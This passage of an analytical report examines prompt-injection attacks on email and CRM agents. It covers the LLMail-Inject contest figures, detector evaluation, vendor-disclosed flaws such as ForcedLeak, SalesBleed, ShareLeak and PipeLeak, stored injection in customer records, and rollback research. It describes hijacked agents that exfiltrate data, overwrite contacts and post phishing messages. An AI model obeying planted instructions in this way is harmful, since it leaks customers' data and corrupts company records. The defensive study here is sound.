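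A log of tool calls may not be enough to tell a hijacking from an error, because both can consist of permitted calls with wrong inputs. An investigator also has to check what the agent read. If a sentence looks suspicious, the investigator can test it by rerunning the agent on a copy of the data, with and without that sentence. Each version needs several runs because models don't always respond in the same way. If the agent searches for confidential files in 18 of 20 runs with the sentence and in none of 20 without it, the sentence is almost certainly the cause.

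That still doesn't establish an attack, because an honest supplier who asks "What are your refund terms?" also causes a search, and the agent may return too much by mistake. To call the run a hijacking, the company needs evidence that someone wrote the text to cause the action. An instruction addressed to the software rather than to Contoso's staff would be good evidence, as would a request to send results to an address unrelated to the invoice.

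After an ordinary error, the company can correct the record and perhaps improve the agent's instructions or its supplier list. After a hijacking, it also has to find out what information has left the company and whether the same sender has written to its other mailboxes.

### A contest with 461,640 attempts

Researchers have much better data on where attacks fail than on hijackings at real companies. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public contest in which 839 people tried to hijack a simulated email assistant. The first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, drew 370,724 attempts. The second phase had stronger defences and drew another 90,916 over five weeks in March and April 2025.

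Each contestant wrote an email, which the organisers added to a small collection of ordinary ones. A simulated user then gave the assistant, which could read and send emails, a fixed request to summarise emails or answer a question. To win, the contestant had to make the assistant send a specific word to a specific address, which it was very unlikely to do by accident. This design separates hijackings from ordinary errors, which a real mailbox doesn't do.

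In the first two of the four levels, the user wanted a summary of the two or ten latest emails, which always included the planted one. In the third, the user asked about a project and the software searched the mailbox for the ten most relevant emails, so the planted email first had to turn up in the search. In the fourth, which comes closest to the invoice scenario, the assistant had to find a profit forecast in someone else's email and send the figure out.

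The assistant ran on one of two models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, both of them weak by today's standards. The organisers tested four defences, separately and together:

- **A text classifier** from Microsoft, trained to recognise prompt injections.
- **An LLM judge**, a language model with instructions to flag them.
- **TaskTracker**, which compares the assistant's internal activity before and after it reads the emails, to see whether it has drifted from its task.
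- **Spotlighting**, which marks the emails as outside material and tells the assistant not to follow instructions in them. It makes the assistant less likely to obey, whereas the others only detect attacks.

Contestants knew which defence they faced and learned after each attempt how far they had got, though they could not see the assistant's answers. Real attackers seldom get such detailed feedback, but they may have more at stake than a prize.

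### The stages of an attack

Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, use the contest data to divide an attack into stages:

1. **Retrieval.** The software finds the planted email and puts it in the model's input.
2. **Passing the defences.** No detector flags the email.
3. **Tool invocation.** The assistant calls the email tool.
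4. **Correct arguments.** The call has the address and the content that the attacker wanted. ("Arguments" are the inputs to a tool call.)
5. **Full success.** All of the above happen in the same attempt.

In the invoice scenario, every email to the mailbox starts the agent, so retrieval is automatic. An attacker who writes to an event-triggered agent therefore doesn't have to rely on an employee asking about the right subject. But retrieval was rarely an obstacle in the contest either. The assistant received the planted email in 97.74% of first-phase attempts.

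The organisers let the assistant process flagged emails as well and recorded what it did. This makes it possible to follow the emails that the detectors caught and the ones they missed. Abdelnabi and colleagues give these rounded figures for the first phase:

| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planted emails in the assistant's input | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
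| Address was correct | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Content was also correct | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only the 3,000 in the left-hand column count as full successes, about 0.8% of all attempts. The rate fell to 0.337% in the second phase, but the organisers had changed most of the defences at once and dropped the two harder levels, so nobody can attribute the fall to a particular improvement.

The assistant called the tool for only 4% of the emails that passed the detectors, compared with 19% of the flagged emails. When it did call the tool, it got the address right about 85% of the time in both groups. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out a trade-off between avoiding detection and getting the assistant to act. An email that gives the assistant a plain order is more likely to work, but also easier to recognise as an attack.

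### What a single success rate hides

According to the table, the assistant made exactly the call the attacker wanted in 24,400 cases, or 6.6% of attempts, and the detectors flagged about 88% of these. This suggests that the detectors contributed a great deal to the low overall rate of 0.8%. However, 6.6% is only a rough guide to how the assistant would have done on its own, because contestants would have written differently without detectors to avoid.

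A company needs to know this because different weaknesses can produce the same attack success rate. One company's filter might stop 99 attacks in 100, while its agent obeys the one that gets through. Another company might have no filter, but an agent that obeys only one attack in 100. Both rates are 1%. If attackers find a wording that the filter misses, the first company's rate could rise to nearly 100%, while the second company's would not change.

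The rate also leaves out partly successful attacks. Among the emails that passed the detectors, 4,200 led the assistant to send an email, but without the required address or content, so they count as failures. They outnumbered the full successes, and at a real company each would mean an unauthorised email, possibly containing a customer's data.

A success rate per attempt also doesn't show how often a determined attacker eventually succeeds. On the fourth level with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried to beat the text classifier eventually did so. The share was 53% for spotlighting, 44% for TaskTracker, 32% for the LLM judge and 17% for all the defences together. On that level, successful teams failed an average of 55 times before beating the classifier and 535 times before beating the judge, though the number varied widely between teams. In the second phase, no one beat the combined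 defences with GPT-4o-mini.

An attack's reported success rate depends on which stage researchers count as success. Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed attacks from the contest on other models and counted every unauthorised tool call. GPT-4o made one in 58% of cases and GPT-5 in 22.8%. These rates are not comparable with the contest's 0.8%, because the replayed attacks did not have to get past a detector or produce a call with the right arguments.

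Hashmi and colleagues' table summarising the stages can be misread in a similar way. For the first phase, it lists a tool-call rate of 11.11% right after the share of emails that passed the defences, but that rate includes calls prompted by flagged emails. Only about 1.9% of attempts both passed the defences and led to a call.

All the stages together cover only one outgoing email. The contest had no CRM and no event trigger, and only the fourth level required the assistant to find anything before it sent its message. An attack that needs three or four calls has more places to fail, but each call can also do damage, for example by changing a record before the agent stops.

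### Predicting where a chain will go wrong

Hashmi and colleagues also tried to predict from the text of an email which stages it would reach. They measured their classifiers with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases the classifier finds).

A classifier trained and tested on random samples of the same data predicted tool calls with an F1 of 0.527. When it was trained on the first phase and tested on the second, its score fell to 0.077. Its score for predicting full success fell from 0.167 to zero. The second test is closer to real use, where a filter faces attacks written after it was trained. A vendor's figures from a random split may therefore be a poor guide to how well its filter will work on future emails.

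Predictions about the later stages seemed to hold up much better. Among emails that had already led to a tool call, the classifier predicted whether the address would be correct with an F1 of 0.939, even on second-phase data. Hashmi and colleagues conclude that the later stages are easier to learn and recommend separate checks on a call's arguments.

The evidence for the first part is weaker than it looks. In the first phase, about 84% of the calls had the correct address. A classifier that always predicted a correct address would therefore have a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 1, which gives

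F1 = 2 × 0.84 × 1 / (0.84 + 1) ≈ 0.91.

The share may have been different in the second phase, but 0.939 is probably not much better than this. On a measure that is less sensitive to how common each outcome is, and on which guessing scores 0.5, the classifier was worse at predicting the address (0.625) than at predicting whether an unflagged email would lead to a call at all (0.704).

The recommendation is still sensible. Once Contoso's agent has prepared an outgoing email, software can read the address and content directly instead of having to predict what the agent might do from the wording of the incoming email.

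The researchers combined their classifiers with fixed rules and a comparison between the user's request and the proposed action. At a strict setting with few false alarms, the combined system had an average F1 of 0.406 across five test datasets, against 0.216 for the best of five existing detectors. GPT-4.1 mini, when asked to judge each text, had a higher average than either. On one dataset made up entirely of attacks on agents, GPT-4.1 mini detected 75% of them and the researchers' system detected 2.3%. The comparison between request and action would need changes for an event-triggered agent, because there is no user request to compare with.

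Their work also shows that a filter can easily block honest mail. A detector trained on two collections of attacks flagged 65.2% of a set of harmless texts that contained suspicious-looking words. After the researchers added such texts to its training data, it flagged 0.6%. Suppliers' emails often contain phrases such as "please disregard the previous invoice", so a company would want to test a filter on its own correspondence.

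### Demonstrations on commercial platforms

Security researchers have demonstrated complete chains of tool calls on platforms that companies use. In the three demonstrations below, a message or form led an agent to look up customer data and email it to an outsider.

The first comes from Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, published by a company that sells security for AI agents. The other two, ShareLeak and PipeLeak, come from Capsule Security, and CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes them in detail.

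| | Zenity's replica | ShareLeak | PipeLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Platform** | Copilot Studio, connected to Salesforce | Copilot Studio | Agentforce |
| **Entry point** | Email to the agent's mailbox | Comment field in a SharePoint form | Public form for sales leads |
| **What started the run** | The email's arrival | Probably the form submission | An employee's request to review the lead |
| **Tools used** | Knowledge search, Salesforce record lookup, email | SharePoint list lookup, email | Lead lookup, email |
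| **Data reached** | A file of account owners and dozens of CRM records | Customers' names, addresses and phone numbers | Many lead records |
| **Vendor's response** | Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it and paid an $8,000 reward | Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it | Salesforce first blamed the configuration, then reported a fix |
| **Dates** | Reported 21 February 2025, fixed 24 April 2025, published July 2025 | Reported 24 November 2025, fixed 15 January 2026, published 15 April 2026 | Published 15 April 2026 |

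As its target, Zenity built a simplified copy of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio and Microsoft had presented on its YouTube channel. The original forwards customers' requests to the right representative and looks up missing details in company databases. Zenity connected its copy to Salesforce. As in the invoice scenario, any email to the mailbox started the agent.

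Over several runs, the researchers first got the agent to disclose the names of its files and tools, then emailed it again and received the contents of a file that listed which employee looked after which customer. A further email led the agent to fetch customer records from Salesforce and send them out. It sent dozens of records from the researchers' own test system, as many as fitted into one email, though Zenity Labs presents this as the theft of an entire CRM. Nobody at the company would have had to click on anything.

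Microsoft did not explain its fix. Zenity's tests suggested that a classifier was now blocking the researchers' emails before they reached the agent, but Zenity warned that other wordings could still work. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* agrees that the fix covers the attack as described but not the general problem. Its author is suspicious of security companies that exaggerate their discoveries, but took this one seriously because Microsoft had. The contest results also suggest that the general problem remains, since more teams beat the text classifier than any other defence.

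In ShareLeak, the researchers put instructions in the comment field of a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists within a company. The agent treated them as instructions from its builder, looked up customer data in connected SharePoint lists and emailed it out. According to CSO Online, the form's contents and the agent's instructions were combined into one piece of text, as can also happen in a trigger payload.

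CSO Online says only that the agent "later ingests" the submission, so it is unclear what started the run. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's severity rating, which lists the attack as requiring no login and no action by a user, so presumably no employee had to prompt the agent. The title is the flaw's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 22 January 2026 as the publication date and classifies the flaw as command injection, a category much older than language models. The flaw's severity score of 7.5 out of 10 reflects only the loss of confidential data. Microsoft rated the effect on data integrity as "none", although an agent with write access could presumably change records as well.

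In ShareLeak, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the agent's behaviour as suspicious, but the data leaked anyway. The LLMail-Inject contest counted a flagged email as a failed attack, which is fair only if the software stops the run when a detector raises an alarm. Claw Times, a small news site, reported that the leak had continued after Microsoft's patch. It probably misunderstood reports that the leak had continued after the behaviour was flagged, since CSO Online does not say that the researchers saw this after the patch, and CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* lists both companies' flaws as fixed.

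PipeLeak differs from the invoice scenario in how the run begins. A stranger fills in a public form, which creates a lead in the CRM, but the agent doesn't act until an employee asks it to review the lead. It then reads the planted instructions, fetches lead records and emails them out. The employee asked about one lead, but the researchers showed that the agent could retrieve many others in the same run, so starting with a human request didn't keep the agent to the task.

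Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the way data left "configuration-specific", because customers could already require human approval. Capsule disputed this answer. According to Claw Times, which cites a statement to VentureBeat, Salesforce later said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and turned on human confirmation by default for agents' email actions.

All three agents could read text from strangers, look up sensitive data and send messages outside the company. TechTarget reports that Capsule warned about this combination, called the "lethal trifecta". Contoso's invoice agent and almost any agent that answers customers' emails from their records also have all three abilities. An agent without one of them could not have completed these chains, but it would also be much less useful for customer service.

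Capsule had a commercial reason to publish. It released both reports on the day it launched its own product for controlling agents and announced $7 million in funding, according to Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026). The vendors' fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real. But the demonstrations don't show how often such attacks would work, because neither Zenity Labs nor CSO Online says how many attempts failed.

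These accounts also show no sign that criminals used the flaws. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an AI-generated entry in its database of AI incidents, classes the Capsule findings as actual harm. This appears to be wrong, since the rating that STAR Labs reproduces lists CVE-2026-21520 as not exploited.

Researchers keep finding similar chains. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes ForcedLeak, an earlier flaw in Agentforce. Another set of Agentforce flaws, SalesBleed, followed in September 2026 and is covered in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026). On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three ways an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, leak data without a click from the recipient.

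## What stays behind in the customer records

When a run ends, the software no longer needs the input it assembled for the model, but the agent's changes to the CRM remain and can affect later work. This is called persistence. In the demonstrations on commercial platforms, the harm was an email containing customer data sent to an outsider. A run can also do harm without sending anything, by leaving false information in a record that people and other agents will use later.

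### Saved text, altered values and derived items

A stranger's message can stay in customer records in three forms. One is saved text, which is the sender's own wording. A web form that creates a lead usually copies the comments into a description field, and an email that becomes a case keeps its subject and body. Ordinary software does this copying, often before any model has read the message.

An altered value is a field that the agent has filled in or overwritten, such as a phone number, a priority or a discount. It may contain none of the sender's words. If a stranger gets an agent to change a supplier's email address, nobody can tell from looking at the new address that it is wrong.

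A derived item is something new the agent made from what it read, such as a task, a summary or a draft reply. It mixes the stranger's claims with the company's data and puts both in the agent's words.

A company that searches its records for suspicious wording may find text saved from an outside message. The search is unlikely to find a false address, and it may miss a summary that left out the suspicious phrase.

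### Stored injection

If saved text contains an instruction and an agent follows it in a later run, the attack is a stored injection. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides such attacks into four stages. The text enters through an ordinary channel (injection), it or something derived from it stays in storage (persistence), a later session loads it into the model's input (incorporation), and it changes what the agent does (activation). The paper uses P for everything in storage and p for the part that the agent loads at a given step. A planted lead that no agent opens does nothing, because it is in P but never in p.

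They model this on stored cross-site scripting (XSS), an old attack on websites. The attacker posts a comment that contains program code, the site saves it, and the browser of anyone who later opens the page runs the code. This can happen long after the attacker has left, and the code runs with the visitor's access to the site, which may be much wider than the attacker's. Similarly, an agent can read a planted lead long after the attacker submitted it, and if it reads the lead on behalf of a sales manager, it does so with the manager's access.

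The comparison is less exact in two ways. A browser runs the code every time, whereas a model may follow a planted instruction on one reading and not on another, so one harmless reading is weak evidence that the instruction is safe. An instruction can also still work after it has been summarized, while program code stops working if someone paraphrases it. Xie and colleagues' definition therefore requires only that the instruction's influence survive, not its original wording.

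To measure how often the whole sequence works, the researchers built a benchmark of 486 cases set in online retail, travel and finance, and tested five models on it. The agent first received the attacker's request and could save something to its memory, its files or a connected application. The researchers then deleted the conversation and started a new session with a harmless request, keeping only what the agent had stored.

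| | Average of all models and settings | GLM-5.1 in online retail |
|---|---|---|
| The attack reached storage | 77.4% | 37.0% |
| Once stored, a later session loaded it | 86.3% | 93.3% |
| Once loaded, it had the intended effect | 64.6% | 100% |
| All three | 41.9% | 34.6% |

GLM-5.1 resisted mainly by not saving the attack. Once the next session had loaded a false entry, the model acted on it every time. This is worrying for CRMs because a web form saves a stranger's text automatically, so the model has no chance to refuse. If the later rates stayed the same, removing the saving step would raise GLM-5.1's overall figure from 35% to about 93%, and the average from 42% to about 56%. These estimates are rough because the attacks that GLM-5.1 agreed to save may have been the more convincing ones.

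Success rates also varied widely with the attacker's aim. Attempts to plant a false fact succeeded in 73.6% of cases, compared with 35.5% for attempts to redirect the agent's actions and 6.8% for attempts to change its preferences or decision criteria. A wrong price or address may therefore be a more common result than a hijacked chain of actions. It is also harder to filter, because a false fact need not look like an instruction. None of the five models was among the strongest available in late 2026. Stronger models may well be better at resisting planted instructions, but it is less clear that they would be better at resisting a plausible false fact they cannot check.

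### Customer records and an agent's own memory

Some agents also keep a private memory of notes and preferences that carries over between sessions, and an attacker can plant text there too. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which text on a web page becomes a "fact" that an agent relies on in unrelated tasks weeks later. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, counts storing an unauthorised rule and acting on it as separate failures, since an agent may store a rule and never apply it.

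Memory and customer records differ in who reads them and when. An agent may load its memory at the start of every session, so a false note there can affect all of that agent's work. It usually opens a customer record only when the task concerns that customer or a search returns it. But other agents, salespeople, the accounts department, and the software that sends out newsletters also use the customer records, so a false record can mislead people who don't use the agent.

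Deleting a note from an agent's memory does not undo the changes the agent made to records based on that note. Likewise, if an agent read a false discount in a lead and saved it in memory as a customer preference, correcting the lead does not correct the memory.

### Why saving makes a message more dangerous

An employee who opens an email from an unknown address can see the address and be suspicious. Once the agent has copied the sender's claim into a CRM field, a colleague who reads the field can't see where the claim came from, and it looks the same as data the company checked itself. The colleague has no particular reason to doubt it, and neither does an agent whose standing instructions tell it to rely on the CRM.

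An agent that saves data can rely on something a stranger wrote in an earlier message, even when the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls have permission. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, point out that developers usually judge an agent's behavior by the current session alone. They give the example of a stored summary that overrides newer evidence because the search ranks it higher.

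Filtering incoming mail doesn't help with text that is already in the database. A company that installs a better filter in June still has the leads it collected in May, and its agents will go on reading them.

### The Einstein demonstration

Employees ask Einstein, the AI assistant in Salesforce's CRM, questions in a chat window. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Zenity researchers showed how an outsider could make Einstein overwrite customers' contact details. Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* explains the demonstration.

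The researchers submitted several support cases containing instructions for Einstein. They could do this without logging in, because companies commonly let customers open cases through a public web form or by email. The cases stayed in the database until an employee asked Einstein for her open cases and followed up with an ordinary question about one of them. The planted text was still in the conversation, and Einstein followed its instructions. It looked up the company's contacts and changed their details one after another before the employee could stop it.

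As delivered, Einstein could not change records. The attack required the company to have added an action for updating contacts, which Zenity Labs says takes two clicks. It also required case automation, and Zenity found hundreds of Salesforce installations with the kind an attacker could target, according to SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*.

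In the written account, every contact ends up with the same useless address, and the company would have needed a backup or a history of changes to recover the originals. The conference version was worse because, as The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports, the new addresses led to a domain under the attacker's control, so the company's later emails to its customers would have gone there. Each new address also contained the old one in encoded form, so the company could in principle have rebuilt its contact list from them.

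It is not entirely clear whether Salesforce has fixed the flaw. Zenity said at the time that Salesforce had declined to fix it. Salesforce told SecurityWeek that it had fixed the specific issue on 11 July 2025 and tested the fix, and that nobody could exploit the flaw any longer. But Zenity Labs wrote at the end of an undated account that the attack still worked and that Salesforce would not give a date for a fix. Zenity probably published this account after 11 July, because it appears above the posts about the August demonstrations on Zenity Labs' *Security Research* page, but the researchers may have written the ending earlier.

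In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents and Agentforce to Hijacking Attacks?*, Morgan quotes a further statement in which Salesforce said it had put "layered, preventive controls" in place. The quoted statement includes no date and no claim that the attack now fails. Neither company appears to have published a later retest. Salesforce's explicit statement to SecurityWeek deserves some weight, but a company that lets Einstein update contacts would be wise to run its own test on dummy records.

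### ForcedLeak

On 28 July 2025, the security firm Noma reported a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce to the company. The flaw, which Noma called ForcedLeak, had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. In the attack The Hacker News describes, an outsider puts instructions in the description field of a public Web-to-Lead form, which creates a lead in the CRM. When an employee later asks the agent to process the lead, the agent carries out both the request and the planted instructions. It looks up other lead information and sends it to an outside web address in an image request.

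The data could leave because Salesforce's list of trusted web domains included an expired one that anyone could have bought for about $5. Salesforce took the domain back and, in September 2025, began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for everything its agents send out.

ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) names three causes: the software did not properly check the context it gave the model, the agent followed planted instructions too readily, and attackers could bypass the rules on outside content. The fix, as Salesforce described it in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, restricted only where the agent could send its output. A planted lead could still reach the agent and perhaps steer it, but the agent would be unable to send the data to the attacker.

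Both articles also advise companies to search their existing leads for submissions with unusual instructions. The patch did not remove anything from the database, so an instruction planted in August would still have been there in October.

### SalesBleed

Zenity Labs published SalesBleed, a set of three related flaws in Agentforce, on 24 September 2026, almost exactly a year after ForcedLeak. As with ForcedLeak, the attack began with a Web-to-Lead form and an employee who later asked the agent about the lead. 三村 (2026) reports in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that the agent could read the accounts table as well as the leads. The researchers had it send out company names and deal sizes, and Poireault quotes their warning that the same method could have reached anything the agent could query.

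The data left without the employee clicking on a link, either when her screen displayed the agent's answer or when Slack, the workplace chat service, prepared a preview of a link the agent had posted. According to Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, Agentforce sometimes showed a notice that it had blocked the content for security reasons even though the data had already left. An employee who saw this notice would reasonably have thought that the protection had worked.

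Another flaw let a planted lead make the agent post phishing messages in a company's Slack channels without asking the employee or showing on whose behalf it was writing. A stranger's text could therefore reach colleagues who had never opened the lead, in a message from a sender they had reason to trust.

Zenity had told Salesforce about the problems on 1 June. Poireault says Salesforce repaired the outgoing-address control on 18 August, and 三村 says the repair was confirmed on 19 August. Salesforce then made the agent's Slack messages show who had caused them (confirmed on 20 August) and made the agent ask for confirmation before posting (21 September). 三村 found no public evidence that criminals had used the flaws.

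| | Einstein demonstration | ForcedLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry point** | Support cases from a web form or email | Web-to-Lead form | Web-to-Lead form |
| **Delay** | Until an employee's follow-up question about her cases | Until an employee has the agent process the lead | The same, and again at each later request |
| **Effect** | Overwritten contact details | Lead data sent outside | Lead and account data sent outside, phishing messages in Slack |
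| **Fix** | Salesforce says July 2025; Zenity's later account disagrees | Trusted addresses enforced, September 2025 | Address control repaired in August 2026, last Slack fix confirmed in September |

In all three cases, an employee had to ask the agent something, without knowing what the question would trigger. The control that Salesforce had introduced after ForcedLeak failed in SalesBleed. The entry point had stayed the same, and the agent still treated text in a lead as an instruction. PipeLeak, which also began with a public lead form, had shown in April 2026 that this weakness remained. Blocking a route by which data can leave is worthwhile, but a company that relies on this alone is exposed again whenever someone finds another route.

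Antipov notes that the planted lead stays in the table, so each new request about it is another chance for the agent to follow the instruction. The attacker only has to submit one form, instead of sending a new email for every attempt, because the company's own staff make the later requests. If each reading had a 2% chance of setting off the attack, 50 independent readings would set it off at least once with a probability of about 64%. Readings of the same text by the same model are probably not independent, so the real figure could be much lower.

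### A false discount

A message can cause lasting trouble even if it contains no instruction. Suppose a hotel buyer fills in a kettle retailer's trade form and asks for 200 kettles with a list price of $40 each. He adds that the sales director has already agreed to a 30% discount. This is untrue, but honest buyers write such things too. The agent processes the form and leaves the following in the CRM.

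| Record | Content | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Lead, description | The buyer's message, word for word | Saved text |
| Lead, discount field | 30% | Altered value |
| Task for the sales team | Prepare a contract for $5,600 | Derived item |
| Task for the warehouse | Reserve 200 kettles | Derived item |
| Summary | Hotel buyer, 200 kettles, 30% discount agreed | Derived item |
| Draft reply | A quote for $5,600 | Derived item |

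The description still attributes the discount to the buyer, but the summary states it as fact. A salesperson with thirty leads to get through reads the summary, sees that the draft matches it, and sends the quote. The summary and the draft seem to confirm each other, but both come from the same sentence.

The next day, another agent compiles the monthly forecast and includes $5,600 from the hotel. A week later, a second hotel in the same chain asks for a price, and an agent that looks up earlier deals with the chain offers 30% off. Meanwhile, the warehouse tells a regular customer that it is out of kettles. Then the sales director sees the contract and says she never agreed to a discount.

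Someone now has to clean up. Deleting the lead may leave the tasks in place, depending on how the company set up its CRM. Clearing the discount field doesn't change the summary, and rewriting the summary doesn't change the quote in the buyer's inbox. The person also has to find the forecast, the offer to the second hotel, any spreadsheet a colleague exported in the meantime, and any note about the discount in an agent's memory. Completed tasks matter more than open ones because they have had effects outside the CRM, but a search for open tasks won't show them.

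It's better for the employee to move the buyer's original message out of the agents' reach before repairing anything else, and to keep a copy for whoever investigates. If the employee corrects the summary while the message is still in the lead, the agent may read the message again and produce the same wrong summary.

### Field history, provenance and lineage

A CRM can keep a field history, which lists a field's earlier values, the time of each change and the account that made it. For the hotel lead, it would show that the discount field was empty until 10:04 on Monday, when the agent's account entered 30%. This is enough to restore the field, but it doesn't show why the agent chose that number. If the agent works with maker credentials, the entry may show the name of the employee who built the agent, who had nothing to do with the lead.

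Provenance fills this gap by recording the source of each action and piece of data. If it stays attached to the data, it can prevent mistakes as well as help to trace them. The entry for the discount would have included a reference to the buyer's form, and a salesperson who saw "source: web form, unverified" next to the 30% would probably have called the sales director.

Lineage is the whole chain of such links. It forms a graph, with an arrow from each item to whatever someone made from it:

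form → discount field → summary → draft → quote in the buyer's inbox

The clean-up list is everything reachable from the form by following the arrows. Field histories contain the items but not the arrows between them, so an investigator who has only field histories must guess the connections from times and matching numbers.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things such a graph can show: what influenced an action and what evidence supported it. A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. In the hotel example, the form influenced the discount field but did not support it, because a buyer's claim doesn't prove what the sales director agreed to. An agent could check for this difference both before and after it writes to a field.

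Influence is also difficult to trace precisely. When an agent compiles a forecast from 400 leads, it takes all 400 as input, and any of them could have affected any number in the result. A cautious system would mark the entire forecast, and everything based on it, as descending from the false form, which would make the list complete but too long to use. A system that recorded only obvious links, such as copied numbers, would miss the cases where the form only made the agent more generous to hotels.

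Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works, including 26 benchmarks and datasets, and found no benchmark that evaluates the complete chain from source to outcome. They also found few reports of systems that protect their logs against later changes. Companies need that protection if an agent can write to the system that holds its log, because an attacker who controls the agent could then alter the evidence. Wang and colleagues chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some.

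### Why restoring a field is not enough

Suppose an agent overwrites a customer's email address on Monday and the company restores it on Thursday. The CRM is correct again, but the invoices the company sent on Tuesday and Wednesday went to the wrong address. If a stranger controls that address, he can read them. The company can use the field history to restore the old address, but not to recall the invoices.

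Restoring the whole database to its state on Sunday night would be worse. It would erase every legitimate change staff and customers had made since, and the invoices would still be gone. Even restoring a single field can introduce an error. If the customer gave a new address on Wednesday, putting back Sunday's value would replace a correct address with an outdated one. A repair program should therefore restore the old value only if the field still contains what the agent wrote, and pass other cases to a person.

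For effects outside the database, engineers use compensating actions, which counteract an earlier action without erasing it. The idea comes from the saga, a method for long database transactions that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem published in 1987. The developer splits a job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and gives each step Tᵢ a compensating action Cᵢ. If the job fails after step k, the software runs Cₖ, Cₖ₋₁, …, C₁, compensating for the latest step first.

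In the hotel example, the retailer would withdraw the quote, release the kettles, close the tasks and clear the discount. Only clearing the discount restores the earlier state. Withdrawing the quote means sending the buyer another email, which may annoy him, and he may argue that the first quote was binding. Releasing the kettles doesn't recover the sale to the regular customer who bought hers elsewhere.

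AI planning researchers use a stricter definition. They call an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state (*POLAR*, 2026). By this standard, filling in an empty field is reversible, sending an email is not, and disclosing a customer's data never is, because no later action can make the recipient forget it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that developers declare how far each tool's effects can be undone. It treats disclosure explicitly, so a lookup or a message doesn't count as harmless just because it changes no record.

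### Research on rollback and compensation

Several research systems apply these ideas to agents. SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the work, and runs them in reverse order if something fails. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) instead logs the agent's actions and uses ordinary software to compensate for them, latest first, on the grounds that having a model work out its own recovery is expensive and unreliable. RAC's design is more convincing for a hijacked agent, because a model that has just followed a stranger's instruction is a poor choice to plan the repair.

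But both systems start repairs when a task fails, and a hijacked task usually doesn't fail. Einstein overwrote the contacts without an error, and the agent that saved the false discount completed its work normally. Someone has to notice the wrong result before repairs can start, perhaps weeks later, when other runs have built on it. Compensating for steps in reverse order is straightforward within one run but much harder across ten runs by several agents, with human edits in between.

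Before a tool call runs, POLAR uses a formal description of the record types and their relations to work out how the call could be reversed. It then scores the call and rejects it if the score is too low. A company could use such a score to let its agent fill in empty fields freely while holding back bulk changes to contact details. POLAR would not have stopped the agent from entering the false discount, because that entry is easy to reverse by clearing the field.

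Restoring an agent to an earlier saved state can cause harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews a security analysis that identified five ways this goes wrong across five agent frameworks. The analysts demonstrated unauthorised email forwarding, a double payment and a way past a malware check. If the software returns an agent to a point before it paid an invoice, the payment still stands, but the agent has no record of it and pays again.

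The remedy is to keep a separate log of effects that have already left the system and to check it before repeating anything. A prototype called ACRFence does this, but only for effects that someone has identified as irreversible. Another system, Planarian, restores local data from a copy and runs compensating actions for changes elsewhere. This works as long as a suitable compensating action exists and succeeds, but none exists for a leaked customer list.

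Most of this work is very recent, and its evidence comes from experiments and prototypes, not from companies that have repaired a damaged CRM. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with lasting data and call rollback the rarest capability. They found that researchers focus more on helping agents store and retrieve information than on controlling or recovering it. They describe their collection as a map of the field, not a complete count.

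## Acting when no person made a request

In the Salesforce demonstrations, planted text did nothing until an employee asked the agent about a lead or a case. An agent with an event trigger doesn't wait for an employee. This removes more than a delay, because someone who makes a request normally supplies three things along with it:

- **Intent:** what the person wants done on this occasion.
- **Authority:** the access rights the agent uses to do it.
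- **Attention:** a person who is waiting for the result and may notice if it is wrong.

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to change Ms Ortiz's delivery address to 12 Mill Lane. The request specifies the customer and the new address. If the agent works with the manager's access rights, it can't open records that the manager couldn't open. The manager would also probably notice if the agent replied that it had updated 300 contacts.

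Now suppose the change begins with an email from someone who says she is Ms Ortiz. The company needs substitutes for the manager's intent, authority and attention. In practice, it uses standing instructions for intent, an employee's or the agent's own access rights for authority, and a log for attention.

### Who starts the run

Runs differ in how much a person contributes at the start.

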